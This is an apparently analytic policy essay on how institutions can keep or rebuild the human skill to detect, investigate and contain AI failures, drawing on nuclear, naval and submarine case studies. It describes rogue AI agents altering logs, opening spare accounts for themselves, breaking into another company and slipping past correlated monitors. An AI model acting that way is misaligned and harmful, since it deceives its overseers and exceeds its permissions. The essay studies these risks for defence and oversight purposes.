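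Investigators at the licensing agency would need a similar skill to find out which of three explanations fitted the eleven false accounts. They would have to choose a test that could rule out at least one explanation, run it, and decide what to test next. An AI that chooses tests well could save them days. But a rogue agent might tamper with their results, a problem the researchers in TasteVal did not face.

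AI is less reliable at judging whether a safety measure is any good, which an agency would need to do when choosing between a supplier's repair and a rival's. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*) and found that two newer models scored close to chance and one scored below it. The experts also disagreed fairly often, so their labels are an imperfect standard. Even so, models had improved quickly at research tasks without improving at this one.

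### When finding faults is faster than fixing them

AI can find security flaws far faster than people used to, and a responder could use it to look for weaknesses that a rogue agent had exploited or left behind. But someone still has to confirm each flaw, write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and install it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a review of Anthropic's public record of flaws found by AI. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 others that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

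That percentage should rise as maintainers work through the reports. Large companies with enough staff can already fix far more flaws. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. That was more than it had fixed in any previous full year, and it credited language models for the volume. This suggests that AI can increase what a well-staffed organisation achieves, but mostly gives a small team a longer list of problems.

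The licensing agency would probably be in the second group. An AI could give the agency's two remaining administrators a list of 400 suspicious settings overnight. If they could not tell which settings were dangerous, they would have to let the AI choose which ones to repair and then repair them, so the agency would again depend on an agent that its staff could not check.

### Shared failure

The new agent might also have the same fault as the old one. This would be a shared failure, in which one fault disables both a system and whatever is meant to check it or stand in for it. The clearest case is when an organisation uses copies of the same model to run and monitor its network. If the model has learned to treat some harmful action as normal, both copies may overlook it.

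Suppose an agent's own checks miss one dangerous change in ten, and a second AI reviewing its work also misses one in ten. Together they will miss about one in 100 if their mistakes are unrelated, but still one in ten if they make the same mistakes. Real systems would fall somewhere in between, so a manager who assumed one in 100 could be far too confident.

A model from another developer helps only if it has separate evidence. At the licensing agency, a different company's AI would have read the same altered logs and reported no problems. A substitute responder needs a source of evidence that the suspect agent cannot edit, like the clerk's staff list. It also needs its own login details and a network connection that the agent does not control.

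The AI companies have a harder version of this problem. CNAS notes that in early 2026 their internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones. If an internal model went wrong, an outside investigator would have to study it with a less capable one. The company might have an equally capable model, but it would often be closely related to the faulty one, built by the same people using similar methods. Investigators would therefore have to choose between a weaker, more independent model and a stronger one that might share the fault.

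The weaker model may often be good enough. Hugging Face used an openly available model to analyse an attack by more advanced ones, and the analysis succeeded because Hugging Face had a complete record of the attackers' actions. After the incident, OpenAI ran its automated review system on some of the records and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. That is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew which records to examine, and the agents had not been trying to get past that particular system. In both cases, AI worked well with sound evidence and people ready to act on it.

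### Failures that the public never hears about

If an organisation uses AI to handle problems smoothly, a warning shot could also become harder to recognise. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares this risk to the power of senior officials in imperial China. The emperor had the final say but could not read every report, so officials who controlled the flow of documents gained great influence. Under the Tang dynasty, some palace eunuchs began as messengers and ended up deciding which reports the emperor saw first. An AI that sorts complaints, summarises evidence and drafts decisions could influence a modern official in a similar way, even if nobody intended it to.

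Niu looked for signs of this in ten wealthy democracies from 2016 to 2024. The study used the AI Incident Database, which collects publicly reported failures, and a United Nations index of how advanced each government's online services are. A 0.1 rise in a country's score on the index, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance that the database recorded any AI incident there the following year. The index had no clear relationship with the number of incidents per resident.

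The finding is suggestive but weak, and Niu describes the analysis as a test of whether the idea is plausible. It uses 80 observations, and the main result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A second method gives a significant result but could use only six of the ten countries. The simplest rival explanation is that better-run governments have fewer AI failures to report. Niu cannot rule this out because nobody knows how many failures went unrecorded. The index also measures online services in general, so it does not show how much any government relied on AI.

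OpenAI's repair of 5 July wiped the agents' message board, which shows how a competent fix can hide a warning sign. The licensing agency could make the same mistake if an AI help desk treated the eleven false accounts as a clerical error and deleted them.

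## What it costs to keep competence or rebuild it

The eleven false accounts would be less likely to go unnoticed at an AI help desk if the licensing agency still employed someone who knew enough to find them odd. The agency would have to pay that person every year, though the incident may never happen. A budget director could reasonably ask whether it would be cheaper to lose the skill and rebuild it if the agency needs it. Nuclear companies, navies and shipbuilders have tried both approaches.

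### A rule for nuclear sites

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects every company licensed to run a British nuclear site to be an "intelligent customer", the British term for a smart buyer. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), a guide for inspectors, says that a licensee may use contractors for work that affects safety, but its own organisation must be able to see when work is needed, specify it, supervise it and decide whether to accept the result. Its staff must know enough to challenge the contractor's method and understand the limits of the result, but they don't have to be able to do the detailed analysis themselves.

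The licensee keeps a document, called the nuclear baseline, that lists the posts whose holders have this knowledge. Before outsourcing a large part of its technical work, it must assess what it might lose and share the assessment with ONR. If it relies on a single specialised contractor for essential safety work, it needs a plan for when the contract ends. That may mean employing enough people to look after the equipment until a replacement arrives. Contractors who work as part of the licensee's organisation can fill some of the key posts, though ONR considers direct employment generally more secure.

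Inspectors can ask the licensee's staff how they wrote a specification, why they chose a contractor and how they judged the finished work. The staff should also be able to lead the presentation of the safety case, the argument that the plant is safe. These checks are harder to satisfy with paperwork than a requirement to sign a certificate every year. At the licensing agency, an inspector might ask the administrators to explain last week's account changes without opening the AI agent's report.

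ONR says decisions about contractors contributed to several accidents and troubled projects, including the Deepwater Horizon explosion and the construction of a reactor at Flamanville in France. These cases explain why the rule exists, but they do not show how well it works. The rule also depends on a regulator with its own technical staff and power over the site's licence, and a government office needs no comparable licence to let an AI agent run its network.

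### Practice that people skip

People can understand a job and still be out of practice at it, so some organisations make them practise. According to an essay in the politics magazine Social Europe, aviation keeps its pilots flying by hand for this reason, but most institutions adopting AI have no such discipline. The US Navy abandoned a similar practice and has been trying to restore it since 2011.

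In 2006 the Navy ended all fleet training in celestial navigation, the method of working out a ship's position from the sun and stars, according to KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*. "We went away from celestial navigation because computers are great," said Ryan Rogers, an instructor at the Naval Academy. The problem, he added, was that "there's no backup." HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars* reported that even a skilled navigator using the stars may be off by several miles, while a satellite fix is accurate to within yards. An error of a few miles matters little in mid-ocean, so celestial navigation can still serve as a fallback.

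The Navy resumed celestial navigation lessons for ships' navigators in 2011 and for Naval Academy students in 2015. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015) describes the students' course as three hours on basic principles, with homework and tests. By 2017 the Navy had added the basics to the training of junior officers and enlisted navigation specialists. But *Ships Must Practice Celestial Navigation* (GeoGarage, 2025) points out that mastery takes dedicated practice at sea.

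Navy rules have required that practice every day since 2015. Buppert, writing for the Libertarian Institute, reports that an instructor named O'Donnell asked more than 1,000 trainee navigators whether they had ever done the daily exercise. Fewer than half said they had, and most admitted that it was the first thing they dropped when administrative work piled up. In the Coast Guard, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Instill Fundamentals Seamanship and Navigation*, most sextants got more attention during annual property inventories than from officers on watch.

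The U.S. Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home* describes a plan for a five-day celestial navigation exercise aboard USS Essex, with every calculation done by hand and positions plotted on paper, without the ship's electronic charts or the Navy's star-sight software. The Navy has also lengthened its main navigation course from five weeks in 2025 to seven, and the U.S. Department of War published a photograph of sailors practising with sextants in May 2026. Twenty years after the Navy stopped teaching celestial navigation, it is still rebuilding the skill, and getting busy people to practise has been much harder than restoring the lessons.

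### Switching the AI off on purpose

An agency could practise working without AI in the same way. On a chosen morning, the licensing agency would disable the agent's credentials and ask its administrators to open accounts for new staff, install an urgent update and find a planted false account. It would need to decide beforehand who could call off the drill, which services came first and how quickly staff should regain control. When the agency restored the agent's access, the agent would at first only suggest changes, so staff could compare its choices with their own.

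A one-day drill would miss monthly and annual tasks. At AccComp, the accounting firm that gave up its software, the errors surfaced only months later. A drill on a quiet weekday also lets managers bring in their best people, whereas Hugging Face's attackers came at a weekend. Staff would also be switching off a cooperative agent, which is easier than switching off one that has opened spare accounts for itself. The agency could make the drill harder by hiding a few working credentials and checking whether staff find them all.

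Social Europe proposes a "dependency index", for which an institution would regularly test its staff with and without AI and track the difference. The essay offers no data from anyone who has tried this, and the difference could be misleading. Suppose staff solve 70% of a set of problems alone and 80% with AI. If a better model then raises the second figure to 95%, the gap grows from 10 points to 25, though the staff are as good as before. An agency would learn more by tracking the unaided score, starting before it adopts AI.

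### Terms for leaving a supplier

An agency that has practised working without its AI agent may be able to do so for a while. To leave the supplier for good, it also needs things that only the supplier can provide, and it has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. The licensing agency could demand complete records of the agent's actions in a form its staff can read without the supplier's software. It could also require an up-to-date list of the agent's accounts and permissions, the right to bring in outside investigators, and a fixed period of help with moving to another system.

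Nuclear licensees must already ensure that their contractors hand over the relevant records, but GAO's April 2026 review found no widely used contract language that American agencies could copy when buying AI. Good contract terms also achieve little if nobody on the staff can use what the supplier hands over, so Burton wants an independent team to run the system before the old contract ends.

A second supplier strengthens an agency's threat to leave the first, but the agency has to pay to test and connect two systems, and the alternative may disappear. In 1995 two teams bid to build Britain's Astute submarines. That June, before the Ministry of Defence had chosen a winner, GEC, the parent company of one bidder, bought the shipyard behind the other.

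### Relearning how to make Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name for a secret material in the W76, a nuclear warhead that American submarines carry. The government made it in the 1980s, then stopped production and dismantled all the production facilities except a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) found that NNSA no longer knew how to make it, because it had kept few records of the process and almost all the experts had retired or left.

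NNSA recognised the risk and had a sensible plan. It would open a new plant in March 2005, leaving two years for practice, and experiment in the pilot plant in the meantime. It would also consider a substitute for Fogbank that was easier to make. But the new plant opened about a year late, and NNSA temporarily moved the pilot plant's money to other programmes. It abandoned the substitute partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again.

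In March 2007, NNSA discovered problems with its final batches. An emergency effort failed to solve them in time, and NNSA finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. The problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant and its technicians ready while they waited.

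The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* reports an explanation published in 2009 by Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons design laboratory. Staff had used historical records to reconstruct the process for making Fogbank, but the new material was purer than the old one, and the warhead needed the impurity. Better records might not have helped if the original workers had not known that the impurity mattered.

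The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group, read GAO's report as evidence of terrible management, not of a lack of technical expertise. GAO's findings partly support this, because NNSA opened the plant a year late and the warhead was delayed by almost exactly as long. But even the original plan allowed two years of practice in a finished plant. NNSA acknowledged, in a reply the Center quoted, that retirements had complicated the work. It also said that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the original.

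NNSA recovered the skill about eight years after the refurbishment programme began. Letting it lapse may have saved money, since keeping a plant and its workers idle through the 1990s could have cost more than $69 million. NNSA could wait because the Navy still had its old warheads, although some of their ageing parts needed replacing.

### Thirteen years to the first Astute

The Astute programme involved far more lost skills. When Britain began designing these nuclear submarines in 1997, it had not designed a new class for almost 20 years. Employment at the shipyard in Barrow had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. The Ministry of Defence had decided to leave the design to its main contractor, GEC Marconi, which had never designed a submarine. The ministry cut its own team at the yard from 50 people to four. RAND's 2011 study for the ministry describes this policy as "eyes on, hands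 off".

The ministry believed that a maximum price in the contract would protect it from rising costs. But the contract made GEC Marconi responsible for design decisions, so the ministry could not easily challenge them. In August 2002, more than five years after signing, it emerged that the project was over three years late and several hundred million pounds over budget. The next year, the ministry agreed to pay about £430 million more, and GEC Marconi, by then part of BAE Systems, absorbed about £250 million.

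Much of the missing expertise came from the United States. In 2003 about 100 designers and managers from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, began helping with the drawings and construction methods. One of them eventually ran the project for BAE Systems. The ministry rebuilt its team at the yard to more than 30 people and took back responsibility for the design of the later submarines.

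| | Fogbank | Astute |
|---|---|---|
| Work restarted | 2000 | March 1997 |
| Serious trouble recognised | March 2007 | August 2002 |
| First finished product | September 2008 | August 2010 |
| Delay | 1 year | 57 months |
| Extra cost | $69 million | £1.35 billion, or 53% |

Lost competence does not explain the whole £1.35 billion. RAND also blames new design software that raised costs when the ministry had expected savings, construction that began before the drawings were ready, and higher inflation than planned. Costs kept changing after that estimate, and the National Audit Office's *The Major Projects Report 2011* (2011) found an increase of £1 billion over the previous three years. Part of this increase came from the government's decision to slow construction, which was meant to preserve skills by avoiding another gap in the industry's work. DefenceTalk's *Royal Navy Faces Shortage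 of Attack Submarines* puts the cost of the slowdown at £200 million and says it would also leave the navy short of submarines.

RAND researchers had earlier compared the cost of keeping such skills with the cost of rebuilding them. In *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base, Volume 1* (2005), Schank, Riposo and colleagues advised Britain to retain a core of designers even when it had little work for them. In *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* (2007), Schank, Arena and colleagues estimated that the US Navy would save money by paying its two submarine yards to keep more designers than they currently needed. The cheapest option was to keep a minimum of about 800 people at Electric Boat and 1,050 at the other yard, including those who still had work. The Navy would also have to spend $30 million to $35 million a year to preserve expertise at one of its own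 research centres.

These are forecasts from a model, and the best numbers depend on when the next design begins. RAND's later study of Astute recommended that governments work out what a gap will cost before they accept one, but it did not conclude that they should avoid every gap.

### How long a unit of 40 would take to recover

An invented example shows how such delays arise. A government unit has 40 specialists who can investigate and contain AI failures. Each year it loses 12% of them and trains nobody, because an AI system now does most of the work. After five years, 21 remain (40 × 0.88⁵ ≈ 21.1).

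The unit then decides to rebuild. It spends the first year recruiting, then takes on enough trainees each year for eight to qualify. It still loses 12% of its specialists a year. The table compares three years of training with one year, and the one-year case assumes that AI tutoring can speed up learning that much.

| End of rebuilding year | Specialists with three-year training | Specialists with one-year training |
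|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 21 |
| 1 | 19 | 19 |
| 2 | 16 | 24 |
| 3 | 14 | 29 |
| 4 | 21 | 34 |
| 5 | 26 | 38 |
| 6 | 31 | 41 |
| 7 | 35 | |
| 8 | 39 | |
| 9 | 42 | |

The unit passes 40 specialists in the ninth year if training takes three years, and in the sixth if it takes one. With three-year training, the unit also shrinks to 14 specialists before any recruits qualify, and those 14 have to do their own work while helping to train up to 24 recruits. If the unit had trained about five people a year from the start, it would never have fallen below 40.

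The example is optimistic in treating a new graduate as equal to a veteran and in assuming that the remaining specialists stay as skilled as they were. Researchers have not established how fast skills fade, and nobody has shown that AI tutoring can cut professional training from three years to one. But if somebody else had kept the skill, the unit could recover faster by hiring qualified people, as Britain did by turning to Electric Boat. Even then, it might struggle to fill its posts. Two years after the Coast Guard decided to take back control of Deepwater, about one in six of its acquisition posts was still vacant.

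Nobody knows how long after an AI warning shot the larger danger would arrive. OpenAI's agents were back online three days after the company's first repair. The two 737 MAX crashes were nineteen weeks apart, and Columbia took off about three months after the foam strike that should have served as a warning. The unit would not have finished training a single recruit in any of those intervals, even with AI tutoring. If the larger danger took ten years to arrive, training with or without AI tutoring would restore the unit in time. A government that relies on rebuilding is betting that it will have years to act after the warning and that it will start immediately.

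### Who pays for the practice

Drills reduce output, which managers may object to, but the loss can be small for office work. Social Europe cites a British government trial in which an AI assistant saved each of 20,000 civil servants about 26 minutes a day. At that rate, each person who worked without AI one day a month would lose just over five hours a year, or about a twentieth of the time saved. Keeping competence costs much more when an agent does whole jobs, because the agency has to employ people who could take over those jobs.

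Good specialists may also leave if they have nothing to do except prepare for an emergency. Schank and colleagues thought submarine designers could improve an existing class or work on designs that might never be built, but doubted that this would fully preserve their skills. People who respond to AI failures can get more real practice, because ordinary failures happen often. A standing team could investigate outages, test suppliers' repairs and run drills for other agencies. A central team like Britain's Government Digital Service could give specialists enough varied work, though each agency would still need people who knew its own network.

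Competition is harder to overcome, because a company that keeps spare staff may lose customers to one that doesn't. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper, argues that AI's benefits build up over years and that accidents cancel some of them. A slower adopter that handles accidents better could therefore end up ahead. Suppose a fast company gains 100 a year from AI and loses 40 to incidents, while a careful one gains 85 and loses 15. The careful company then nets 70 a year and the fast one 60. But if losses from incidents were a quarter as large, the fast company would net 90 and the careful one about 81.

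Jackson's argument rests on hypothetical futures, so it cannot show which of these cases is closer to the truth. The argument is also weaker when an incident harms others, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A rule that applied to everyone, like the one for nuclear sites, would stop domestic rivals from gaining an advantage by skipping the practice, but it would not bind competitors abroad.

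### Which tasks need protected people

An institution with a limited budget should protect the skills it would need first and could not borrow in time. Of the six response tasks, deciding and containing are the clearest cases. At the licensing agency, both have to happen within hours, and outside engineers could not learn the network that quickly. The official who decides and the administrators who carry out the decision therefore need regular practice.

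Finding the cause comes next. AI can do much of the reading, as it did at Hugging Face, but someone still has to recognise a bad explanation. Several agencies could share specialists to do this and to judge proposed repairs, which hired engineers could carry out over the following weeks. Detection depends more on independent records, like the clerk's staff list, than on manual skill, but someone still has to notice when two lists disagree and care enough to ask why.

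Services differ in how much skill they need to keep running without AI. A licensing agency could close for a week while people kept driving on their old licences, but a water company could not close at all and would need enough trained operators to cover every shift. This staffing makes manual operation the most expensive skill to protect, so it makes sense to limit it to essential services and to the lowest level of service that keeps people safe.
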